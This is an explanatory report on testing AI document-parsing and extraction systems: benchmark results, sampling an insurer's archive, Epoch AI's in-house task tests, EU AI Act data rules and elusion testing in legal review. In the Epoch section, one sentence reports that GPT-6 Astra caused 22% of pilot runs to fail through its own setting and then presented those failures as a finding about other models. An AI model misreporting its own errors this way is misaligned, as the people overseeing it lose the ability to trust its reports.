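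Patel and colleagues then gave the same model 400 Indian-style cheques from a public collection, with different banks and day-first dates. Its F1 fell to 0.593, and it returned the date 06/05/2024 for all 400 cheques. The model appears to have been ignoring the date on the page. Every cheque in its training data was dated 2024, and the original test cheques came from the same table of values, so a model that had stopped reading the year could still pass that test. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored lower on the original test, at 0.906, but kept 0.788 on the Indian-style cheques, so a buyer relying on the original test would have chosen the model that did worse on unfamiliar cheques. The study used no customer documents, so its scores shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real cheques.

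### The same pages, clean and photographed

When the source or layout changes, the words on the page change too, so it is hard to tell how much of a drop in performance is due to scan quality. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which keeps the content fixed across three versions of each page. It tests document parsing, which means turning a page image into text, tables and formulas in the right order, without picking out particular fields. Language models generated the 1,475 pages, which include invoices, medical records and contracts. The clean version comes straight from the computer. The digital version has simulated damage, such as the effects of ageing, photocopying or uneven light. For the real version, the researchers photographed printouts, photocopies and screens with a phone, or took screenshots and compressed them as social media services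 do.

The test covered 58 systems released up to September 2026. Each system's score, from 0 to 100, averages its accuracy on text, formulas and tables. The average score was 3.34 points lower on the digital version of the pages than on the clean pages, and 11.61 points lower on the real version. A different system had the highest score in each condition.

| System | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
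|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | **87.2** | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | **81.0** | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | **75.7** |
| Average of all 58 | 68.8 | 65.5 | 57.2 |

TeleOCR, a specialist parser, ranked first on clean pages but eighth on real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model from Google, rose from sixth to first, losing only about four points. General models as a group held up better than specialists. They lost 9.3 points on real captures, compared with 14.2 for specialists that analyse the layout before reading each region.

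Developers often prepare for bad scans by simulating damage, because software can apply it to thousands of pages at almost no cost. Here, simulated damage lowered performance by less than a third as much, on average, as real conditions did. GLM-5.3-Flash and TeleOCR also both scored higher on the simulated pages than the system that did best on real captures.

The versions differed only in how the page was captured, and the published examples are mainly reading errors. On an angled photograph of a creased menu, one parser left out the word "Hazelnut", which it read correctly on the other two versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned revenue growth of +11% into 112% on a page with simulated uneven light but got it right on the real capture. Errors also occurred on clean pages, such as one where GLM-OCR changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370, although it copied the same amount in words correctly.

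The pages themselves are synthetic, with little handwriting and no old books, so the scores don't measure performance on an ordinary archive. The researchers judged 83 of the real captures very difficult to read, mostly photographs of long pages. Excluding these captures hardly changed the rankings.

### Long documents and missing records

The effect of length is clearest in extraction, where a system fills in the fields that the user specifies. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents totalling 4,869 pages. All five authors work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, one of the systems tested. The table gives F1 scores for six of the systems, as percentages, by document length and for scanned documents of any length.

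| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages | Scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 74.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 93.1 | 84.8 | 26.8 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 71.1 |

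Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9% on short documents to 27.9% on long ones. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus dropped only slightly, from 96.6% to 94.4%, as did Reducto Deep Extract, another commercial service, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gemini and Qwen had to produce the whole answer in a single call. A coding agent can reread the document, write a program to process its records and check the result, and the two commercial services also work in several steps.

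Most of the loss came from missing records. The systems that failed on long documents generally read the first part of a list correctly and then stopped, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limits on how much a model can handle in one pass. On tables of more than a thousand rows, Gemini scored 1.5%. A clerk who compares a few extracted values with the page may never notice the missing records, because every value in the output can be right. Counting the records or comparing the sum of their values with a printed total would be a better check.

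ExtractBench's groups of documents differ in content as well as length, whereas PureDocBench has the same content in each group. Length can't explain why Reducto and Claude Code both scored about ten points lower on medium documents than on long ones. Many of the long documents are synthetic lists modelled on real filings, such as registers of a fund's holdings, and an ordinary accounts department may never receive a table with a thousand rows.

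A single score can also hide a system's weakness on scans or long documents. Claude Code handled long documents well but scored only 74.2% on scans, while Qwen handled scans well but struggled with length. A buyer evidently can't infer much about robustness to one kind of change from robustness to another. The average also depends on the mix of documents. For an operator with only short documents, the gap between LlamaExtract and Gemini would be about 9 points. If 30% of the operator's documents were long and the rest short, the same figures would give averages of 95.9% and 69.9%, a gap of 26 points.

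LlamaIndex's product came first overall, and the company chose the documents and wrote the field definitions. For some of the real documents, it accepted a value as correct when several extraction systems agreed on it, and human reviewers settled disagreements. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and the company has published the data and scoring code. But there is more reason to doubt the ranking than the sharp drops on long documents, which affected many systems and have a plausible cause.

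### Errors that earlier scores missed

LlamaIndex, which sells a parser called LlamaParse, has also published two tests of document parsing, and LlamaParse came first in both. In the first, *ParseBench*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) argued that existing tests contained too few business documents. By their count, business documents made up only 6% of OmniDocBench, the most widely used of these tests, and mathematics papers made up 42% of another. They collected 2,078 pages from insurance, finance and government, but this selection isn't an ordinary workload either. More than half of the pages with tables came from a single system for insurance filings, and the researchers deliberately included very hard pages.

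They also objected to scoring a page by its overall similarity to the correct text. On a page of 3,000 characters, one wrong digit changes about 0.03% of the text, even if it turns an interest rate of 2.0% into 2.9%. A harmless difference in how two systems write the same table can lower the score more than that error does.

The company's later test suggests that the first ParseBench had not solved this problem. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page on which Mistral OCR 4.1 invented an entire table of percentages. The earlier measure of faithfulness gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as a LlamaParse output with no invented content. The new measure gave the Mistral output 58.7 and the LlamaParse output 100.

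The new score, S = min(m, c), is the lower of two numbers. The first, m, measures how much of the page's content the system recovered. The second, c, is a cap that starts at 100 and falls with each error, depending on its severity. A system therefore can't make up for a serious error by copying the rest of the page well. Doulcet and colleagues decided that one critical error, such as a wrong value on a form, should take off at least ten points however long the page is, and that harmless differences should take off none. They then altered correct outputs to see how the scores changed. When critical errors involved formatting, such as a line struck through in a contract, the new score deducted enough for 96% of them, compared with 5% for the old score.

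That comparison favours the new measure, because the researchers developed it using the same kinds of deliberate change. They also set the severity levels by their own judgement, though a user can adjust the penalties. The invented table is convincing evidence without the comparison or the severity levels. The documents hadn't shifted in this case, but a serious reading error still went unrecorded because the scoring method had no good way to count it. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, this is an evaluation gap, as with the GPT-4o update.

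### Documents with their own rules

By late 2026, many systems scored above 95% on existing extraction tests, and reading errors had become less common on ordinary pages. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another test from LlamaIndex, focuses on what was still difficult. Its 100 documents contain diagrams, charts, maps, private terminology and rules for combining figures. The errors systems make on them are often errors of interpretation.

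One document imitates the reports in which American investment managers list their holdings. A table on page 5 values a holding in Aveling Power at 181,170. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all earlier tables, and such an amendment begins on page 30. The correct value, 164,865, is on page 32. A system that misses the note can read page 5 perfectly and still return the wrong value, and the same mistake would make 308 of the document's 3,986 values wrong.

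In another document, a hotel defines any company booking for 11 or more clients as "hosted", whichever form the company used. One company has booked for 30 clients on a gift form, so a system that classifies bookings by form will put this one in the wrong category. If the system reads only the booking page, this is like concept shift, because the same entry would have a different correct answer at another hotel. If it reads the whole document, including the definition, this is covariate shift, because few test sets contain documents with such rules.

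The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of the 100 documents without error. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59, and LlamaIndex's own best product extracted 56. Zhang and colleagues read the coding agents' work records and found sophisticated programs that failed because of one misapplied rule, such as which items to include in a total.

Scores for individual values are much higher than this. GPT-6 Astra's average F1 was 96.3%, because a document with one wrong value among hundreds still scores close to 100%. When errors are independent, the chance of reading a whole document correctly is the product of the chances of reading each field correctly. The best model in the John Hancock study scored 0.935, 0.992, 0.960 and 1.000 on a cheque's four fields. The product of these is 0.890, and the model got all four fields right on 88.9% of cheques. At 99% per field, a form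 with 40 fields would be free of errors only about two times in three. An operator that wants to process documents without human review needs to know the share of documents that are entirely correct.

Such an operator can't take the 61% as a forecast, because all the documents are synthetic and the researchers made them harder until most of a group of pilot systems failed. They acknowledge that documents with so many difficulties don't represent ordinary workloads. Some of the pilot systems also appeared in the final results, and this process may have lowered their scores. In a small check of realism, six volunteers tried to tell a generated page from a real customer's page and picked the real one 37.9% of the time. They were allowed to abstain, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The clearest signs of a fake were handwriting made from computer fonts and missing company logos.

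### How the choice of pages reorders systems

Many buyers look at a public ranking first. In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) studied how much such a ranking depends on the pages in the test. They ran 16 systems on the 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench and ranked the systems separately for each of nine page types and five layouts. They also used a scanned copy of every page. All of these rankings cover only text accuracy, excluding tables and formulas.

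Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs. Between the original pages and the scans, τ was 0.80, so 12 pairs changed order. Between page types it averaged 0.475, or about 31 pairs, and the average between layouts was similar. Between academic papers and research reports it was only 0.067, with 56 pairs changing order. The ranking on one was therefore almost useless for predicting the ranking on the other, although both consist largely of dense text.

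The parser dots.ocr ranked first overall but tenth on academic papers and sixth on scans. Dolphin 1.5 ranked eleventh overall but fourth on three-column pages, of which there were only 52. Rankings on small groups of pages vary more by chance. Each page type also consists of different pages, whereas the scans show the same pages as the originals. Some of the difference between how page type and scanning affect rankings is therefore probably noise.

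The modest effect of scanning can be reconciled with the results of PureDocBench, where the leader changed with each kind of capture. Afolabi and Lee used only flat scans, which distort a page much less than a phone held at an angle does, and PureDocBench also scores tables and formulas. Vendors may describe both office scans and customers' photographs as "scanned documents", but the two could easily require different systems.

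Afolabi and Lee found a third source of disagreement in OmniDocBench's reference answers, which are stored in two formats that divide the page into pieces differently. When outputs were scored piece by piece, switching format reversed the order of nearly a third of the pairs of systems. The same GLM-OCR output on the same pages ranked second with one format and thirteenth with the other. Both formats are valid, but an operator's idea of a correct answer may be closer to one than the other. An operator can still use a public ranking to draw up a shortlist, then choose between the candidates by testing them on a sample of its own documents (see "Sampling an insurer's archive before deployment").

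## Sampling an insurer's archive before deployment

An operator can estimate an AI system's error rate in deployment by testing it on a random sample of the operator's own documents. The following example and its figures are invented. A private health insurer received 400,000 documents in the past year, mostly doctors' bills, prescriptions and claim forms. Clerks type five fields from each document into the claims system: the policy number, the patient's name, the clinic, the date of treatment and the amount. The insurer is considering an AI document reader that would fill in these fields and let the claims system pay small claims with no human check. According to the developer, the reader makes a mistake on 3% of the documents in the developer's test set.

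### Listing the channels and drawing the sample

The insurer first lists every channel through which documents arrive. Staff name the website, email, the post and photographs from the phone app, and a mailroom worker adds a fax machine that a few clinics still use. The logs of these five channels record 400,000 documents, but the archive's index has only 372,000. The insurer's old text-recognition software had rejected the other 28,000, so clerks typed them in by hand and left the files in a separate folder. The insurer adds these files to the list of documents it will sample from, because the new reader will receive files like them.

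The insurer also has to decide what counts as one document. A customer may scan four bills into a single file, and splitting that file by hand before the test would remove a difficulty that the reader will face in deployment. The insurer therefore counts each file, as received, as one document.

A program numbers the files and picks 1,200 at random, so each file has a 0.3% chance of selection. The program then randomly divides the selected files into a test sample and a retest sample of 600 files each. The insurer withholds the retest sample from the developer until the developer has made repairs.

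Taking 30 documents from each of 20 days would be easier but less informative, because a clinic often sends its bills in one batch and documents from the same day therefore tend to resemble each other. A clustered sample of n documents gives roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number taken from each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. With m = 30 and ρ of only 0.05, the 600 documents would give about as much information as 245 independent ones.

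### How many documents to draw

For an expected error rate p and a margin of d either way, the usual 95% formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the insurer expects an error rate of 10% and wants a margin of 2 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 864 documents. It settles for 600, which gives a margin of 2.4 points. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many documents as a margin of 2, about 3,457.

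The required sample size barely depends on the size of the archive. An operator with 5,000 documents a year would still need to sample about 737 of them for the 2-point margin, so a small firm has to test a much larger share of its documents than a large one.

### Labels and the pass mark

Two clerks independently label all five fields on every document, without seeing the reader's output. The insurer doesn't reuse the values already in its claims system, though that would save time, because clerks sometimes correct those values after a phone call, so they don't always match the page. Palm and colleagues had the same problem with the values that CloudScan's customers had saved.

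The two clerks agree on 561 documents in the test sample and differ on 39, which a senior colleague settles. Of these differences, 28 are slips, about 14 by each clerk. With only one clerk, a perfect reader would have appeared to get about 14 documents wrong, or 2.3%. If the slips are independent, both clerks will slip on the same document less than once in 600 documents. The slips probably aren't quite independent, since a barely legible prescription is hard for anyone to read.

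The other 11 differences come from an unclear instruction. For bills that cover several visits, one clerk had recorded the date of the earliest visit and the other the date of the latest. The insurer's deadline for claims runs from the latest visit, so the written rule becomes to use that date, and the clerks correct their labels in both samples. The developer's labellers may well have chosen the earliest visit, which would be a concept shift.

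Before running the reader, the insurer writes down the pass criterion. A document counts as wrong if any of its five fields is wrong or missing. Using the reader would save €1.20 a document, after allowing for the clerks' mistakes, and a wrong document costs an average of €15 to find and correct. The reader therefore breaks even at an error rate of 1.20/15, or 8%. To be reasonably sure of doing better than that, the insurer requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 8%. With 600 documents and the Wilson interval, this allows at most 34 wrong documents.

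This rule is strict. A reader with a true error rate of 6% would be worth buying, but it would make more than 34 errors, and so be rejected, about 60% of the time. The insurer could reduce that risk by using a larger sample or by accepting a greater risk of buying a reader that loses money.

### The result, by channel and by type of error

The insurer runs the exact version it would buy, with the settings it would use, and counts a crash or an empty answer as an error. The reader gets 54 of the 600 documents wrong, an error rate of 9% (95% interval about 7.0% to 11.6%), so it fails.

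| Channel | Documents in the year | Share | In the sample | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 180,000 | 45% | 268 | 8 | 3.0% |
| Email | 120,000 | 30% | 183 | 14 | 7.7% |
| Post, scanned | 60,000 | 15% | 88 | 15 | 17.0% |
| Phone photograph | 32,000 | 8% | 49 | 13 | 26.5% |
| Fax | 8,000 | 2% | 12 | 4 | 33.3% |
| All | 400,000 | 100% | 600 | 54 | 9.0% |

The developer's 3% figure may have been accurate for clean digital files, since the reader does equally well on files from the website. At 9%, the reader would save the insurer €480,000 a year in typing but cost it €540,000 in corrections.

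Next, somebody reads all 54 documents and sorts them by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Documents | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misread characters, mostly on photographs and poor scans | 17 | Have the phone app ask for a sharper photograph |
| Right characters in the wrong field, such as the billing date | 14 | Further training by the developer |
| Several bills in one file, with only the first one read | 11 | Split such files automatically |
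| Insurer's own rule not followed, such as which visit's date to use | 7 | Add the rule to the reader's instructions |
| No output, because the file was locked or damaged | 5 | Send the file to a clerk |

These counts help set priorities but are rough. The 11 combined files are 1.8% of the sample, with a Wilson interval of about 1.0% to 3.3%, or 4,100 to 13,000 files a year.

The list also shows why the insurer had to set the rules beforehand. A manager who wanted the reader could now argue that the five empty answers do no harm, because a clerk would notice them, and that the seven errors on the insurer's own rules are not the developer's fault. Both arguments are plausible, and leaving out those 12 documents would lower the error rate to 7.0%, just below the break-even point.

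None of the 54 errors attached a bill to another customer's policy, the mistake the insurer fears most. If the true rate of such mistakes is r, the chance of seeing none in 600 documents is (1 − r)^600, which is 5% when r is about 0.5%. The result therefore still allows a rate of up to about 0.5%, or 2,000 documents a year. This bound is roughly 3/n for a sample of n documents, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 documents without a single such mistake. Having the claims system check that the name and policy number belong together would take less work.

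### Rare types and unseen layouts

Faxes make up about 2% of the archive, so a sample of 600 documents contains about 12 of them. The reader gets 4 of the 12 wrong, an error rate of 33%, but the interval of 14% to 61% is too wide to be useful. The insurer therefore draws another 150 faxes at random from the rest of the year's 8,000, and the reader gets 45 of them wrong. The combined error rate is 49 out of 162, or 30%, with an interval of 24% to 38%. At that rate, the insurer can reasonably leave faxes to its clerks.

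Adding the extra faxes to the total as they are would be a mistake. The insurer has now tested 750 documents and found 99 wrong, which looks like an error rate of 13.2%. But faxes make up 22% of those documents and only 2% of the archive. In a stratified sample, each group counts according to its true share. The reader got 50 of the 588 other documents wrong, or 8.5%, so the estimate for the archive is

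0.98 × 8.5% + 0.02 × 30.2% = 8.9%

The additional 150 documents hardly make this overall figure more precise. Their value is in what they tell the insurer about faxes.

The insurer could draw more faxes because it knew it received them. It may not have identified other rare kinds of document yet. If a clinic's unusual bill makes up 0.1% of the archive, or 400 documents a year, a sample of 600 has a 55% chance of containing none. The Good-Turing method estimates the combined share of the archive made up of kinds of document missing from the sample. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

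To use it, someone groups the 600 documents by layout and counts the layouts that occur exactly once. If there are 48, the estimated chance that the next document has a layout not in the sample is 48/600, or 8%. This works because each document in turn can be treated as the "next" one after the other 599. In those 600 trials, the layout is new only for the 48 documents whose layout occurs once.

If another 20 layouts occur exactly twice, the standard error is about √(48 × 0.92 + 2 × 20)/600, or 1.5 percentage points. New layouts would then make up roughly 5% to 11% of future documents, if the document mix stays the same.

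The 9% error rate needs no correction for these unseen layouts, because the 48 unique documents already represent them in a random sample. The reader got 12 of those 48 wrong (25%), compared with 42 of the other 552 (7.6%). The estimate matters more if the developer adjusts the reader to suit the 600 documents, because the reader may then improve on the layouts in the sample but not on the 32,000 documents a year with other layouts.

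### How convenient samples mislead

Suppose the insurer had instead asked a claims manager to choose 600 typical documents, and the manager, thinking of files that cause no trouble, picked 80% from the website, 18% from email and 2% from the post. With the error rates in the table, the reader would get about 4.1% of them wrong and pass easily. The measured error rate would probably be even lower, because the manager would also pick the cleaner files within each channel. A manager who distrusted the reader could make it fail by choosing crumpled prescriptions. No formula gives a valid confidence interval for either selection, because nobody knows each document's chance of being chosen.

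Even a random sample from the archive's index would miss the rejected files, because the index contains only files that the old software had processed successfully. In the test sample, 558 documents came from the index and 42 from the folder of rejected files. The reader got 33 of the 558 wrong, or 5.9%, and 21 of the 42, or 50%. A test on the indexed files alone would have given a confidence interval of 4.2% to 8.2%, which excludes the 9% error rate the insurer found across all 600 documents. A larger sample from the index would have made the insurer more confident in the wrong figure. With 10,000 indexed files and the same error rate, the interval would be 5.5% to 6.4%.

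The old software and the new reader have trouble with many of the same files, so a sample limited to files the old software processed successfully leaves out many of the files the new reader would fail on. Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents have a related problem with the files it rejects, and they sample those files separately (see "Legal document review and the sampling of discarded files").

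### The retest

The developer receives descriptions of the 54 errors and repairs the reader. The repaired version gets 15 documents (2.5%) wrong on the test sample and 30 (5.0%) wrong on the retest sample, which the developer has never seen. The interval for the retest error rate is 3.5% to 7.0%, so the reader passes.

The repairs lowered the error rate by about 4 points, not the 6.5 estimated from the test sample. Of the 600 documents in the retest sample, 51 have a layout that did not occur in the test sample, close to the Good-Turing estimate of 48. The repaired reader gets 11 of those 51 wrong (22%) and 19 of the other 549 (3.5%). It has improved mostly on layouts that the developer had a reason to study.

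The insurer can use the retest sample only once for this purpose. A reader with a true error rate of exactly 8% has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the developer sent ten such versions, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as one in six. If the reader had failed again, the insurer would have needed to draw and label another 600 documents for the next test.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

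An operator whose work isn't processing documents can test models on a selection of its own tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has done this with its employees' work. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare those results with the index.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of the index.

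An earlier round in October had a similar result. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, but no model could reliably meet Epoch's standard. The leading proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while models with downloadable weights struggled even with those. Models fell short on open-ended tasks requiring broader judgement, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

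The idea for the test came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), which criticised the use of complex benchmarks to predict when AI could do people's jobs. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to hand some of his own work to AI, which failed every task. For the October round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used 11 tasks that staff do regularly, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help. The two best models' output met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

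Grading against Epoch's own standard exposed errors that an automatic score could easily miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow and still produced a cluttered chart. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean Epoch can automate 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs from an employee.

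The researchers chose the tasks themselves rather than sampling Epoch's work at random, and they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing tasks that a model can already do lowers its average. If all tasks counted equally, a model that scored 65% on 11 tasks and 100% on the one removed would average about 68%. The choice makes sense for tracking progress on work that models can't yet do, but the average doesn't estimate how much of Epoch's total work a model could take over. To estimate that, Epoch would have to list every task its staff completed over a period such as the past quarter and sample at random from the list.

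The comparison between models is more reliable than the averages because both models attempt the same tasks, but chance still matters in a set this small. If the difference between two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks would be 20/√11, or about 6 points. A gap of 8 points could easily arise by chance.

### Cost, privacy and change

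Labelling is the main expense in the insurer's case. If a clerk needs four minutes per document, two clerks need a combined 160 hours for the 1,200 documents in the two samples and another 20 hours for the extra faxes. At €40 an hour, that is €7,200, which is small compared with the €60,000 a year that the insurer would have lost with the unrepaired reader. Labelling can cost far more when documents are longer, because a clerk might need a whole day to label a table with a thousand rows, like those in ExtractBench.

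The sample also contains medical information. The insurer can run the reader on its own computers and have its clerks label the documents, but the developer needs some description of the errors to fix them. Blacking out names changes the page, and a recreated bill has only the properties that somebody thought to copy, as with the benchmark values in the Jitskit database. The insurer might instead let the developer's staff inspect the 54 documents on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement and with data-protection advice.

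A sample from the whole year covers every season, but its mix of documents doesn't match any particular month. If phone photographs rise from 8% to 20% of documents during the winter, the unrepaired reader's error rate would rise from 9% to about 11.3%, even if its accuracy on each channel stayed the same. The test sample has only about 50 documents from each month, too few to distinguish an error rate of 9% from 15%. An insurer worried about the winter should draw extra winter documents and reweight them, as it did with the faxes.

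Last year's archive can't contain a form that the government introduces next April, or bills from a chain of clinics that hasn't opened yet. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't cover them either, because it assumes that new documents come from the same mix as the old ones. The insurer can keep drawing a small sample after deployment. Twelve documents a week would add up to about 600 a year, although a sudden change might take weeks to show. The insurer can also begin with silent running, in which the reader processes live documents while clerks continue to type the values that the insurer uses (see "The Epic sepsis model in hospitals").

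### Representative data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on representative data for developers ("providers") of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as amended in July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data.

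The operator's main duty on data is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an operator that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must also follow the developer's instructions for monitoring the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system.

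These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

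The insurer's reader would probably fall outside these rules anyway. Annex III, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's published examples place health-insurance claims management outside that category. Even a system covered by Annex III may not count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* lists turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents as examples.

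The position could change with the use. If the insurer fed the reader's output into a system that assesses applications for life insurance, that system would normally be high-risk, and the insurer would control its input data. The European Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for decisions on public healthcare benefits, but only where a case handler must review the information in the reports. A public health fund that paid or refused claims directly from a reader's output might not qualify for the exemption.

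Neither article sets a sample size, defines "sufficiently representative" numerically, or explicitly requires a test on a random sample of the operator's own data. A developer that sells to hundreds of insurers could argue that a broad collection of insurance documents represents the intended setting, even if it contains no faxes. The operator's duty concerns whether its inputs suit the system, and the insurer has little control over what its customers send. It can keep faxes out of the system, but it needs a test like this one to learn whether that is necessary.

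## Legal document review and the sampling of discarded files

Lawyers have tested software on samples of their clients' own documents for more than a decade. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other. Electronic discovery means finding and handing over the requested emails, messages and other electronic files. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, use "review" to mean identifying which documents in a collection meet the opponent's requests; lawyers call these documents "responsive", or simply relevant. A company may have to search a million files of which only a few per cent are relevant, so its lawyers let software discard most of them unread. They then read a random sample of the discarded files to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

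The lawyers' test is easier than the insurer's in one respect. The lawyers sample the same files the software has just sorted, whereas the insurer sampled last year's documents to forecast errors on next year's.

### Technology-assisted review and the control set

Technology-assisted review (TAR) traditionally means software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts which of the others are relevant. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 guide by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes the two established forms of TAR. (Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.) In TAR 1.0, experts label a set of training documents, and the software then scores the rest of the collection. The experts also label a control set, a random sample that the software never trains on. Comparing the software's predictions with these labels gives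 an estimate of recall and precision.

If the estimate is too low, the lawyers add training documents and compare again. Each round makes the control set less independent, so they commonly draw a fresh random sample for the final check.

In TAR 2.0, the software retrains continuously while people review, and moves the unread documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The lawyers stop when hardly any new relevant documents turn up. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most rules for deciding when to stop such a review had no valid statistical guarantee, and used random samples to devise rules that had one. They also showed that continuing past the recall target was a major source of unnecessary cost.

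### The elusion test

Suppose a company collects 100,000 documents for a lawsuit. The software marks 10,000 as relevant, and the lawyers read these and find that 8,000 are, so precision is 80%. To calculate recall, the lawyers also need to know how many of the 90,000 rejected documents are relevant. They read a random 1,500 of those and find that 15 are relevant.

This is an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of rejected documents that are relevant, here 15/1,500, or 1%. One per cent of 90,000 is 900, so

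recall ≈ 8,000/(8,000 + 900) = 90%

The 95% interval for the elusion rate is about 0.6% to 1.6%, or roughly 550 to 1,480 missed documents, which puts recall between 84% and 94%. These ranges reflect only the sampling error in drawing the 1,500 documents and assume that the lawyers labelled every document correctly.

The elusion rate is the share of rejected documents that are relevant. Most rejected documents are irrelevant anyway, so a 1% elusion rate doesn't mean 99% recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software marks 100,000 documents as relevant, but only 55,000 of them are. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 rejected, so the elusion rate is 5% while recall is 55%. Software that rejected every document in a collection where 2% were relevant would have an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero.

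According to Sidley, a law firm, the two sides in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disagreed on whether to measure the search by recall or elusion. The plaintiffs also wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, while OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of 5. By the usual worst-case formula, the plaintiffs' choice requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385.

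In July 2026, the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed to a maximum elusion rate of 3% (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026). In the 100,000-document example, this limit would allow 2,700 missed documents and a recall of only 75%. As Twigger explains in a podcast about the case, the protocol also requires the parties to report recall and precision. A low elusion rate therefore could not hide a very poor search.

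### The Broiler Chicken order

In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case against American chicken producers, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a more thorough check. The e-discovery researcher Maura Grossman served as special master, an outside expert whom a court appoints to help settle disputes.

Under the order, a party that believed it had found substantially all the relevant documents had to divide its collection into three groups and sample each. This is a stratified sample, like the one the insurer used for faxes. The table applies the order's sample sizes to the 100,000-document example, assuming people had read 20,000 of the 90,000 rejected documents.

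| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 20,000 | 500 | 14 | 560 |
| Rejected by software, unread | 70,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 350 |

Estimated recall is 8,000/(8,000 + 560 + 350), or 90%. An elusion test on the unread documents alone would have given an estimate of 96%, because it leaves out the 560 relevant documents that human reviewers rejected.

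The party had to mix all 3,000 sampled documents together and give them to a lawyer who knew the case. This lawyer labelled them without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it before. The opponent and the special master then received the results, the recall estimate and a copy of every relevant document that the review had missed, except legally privileged ones. If the two sides couldn't agree that the review was substantially complete, the special master decided.

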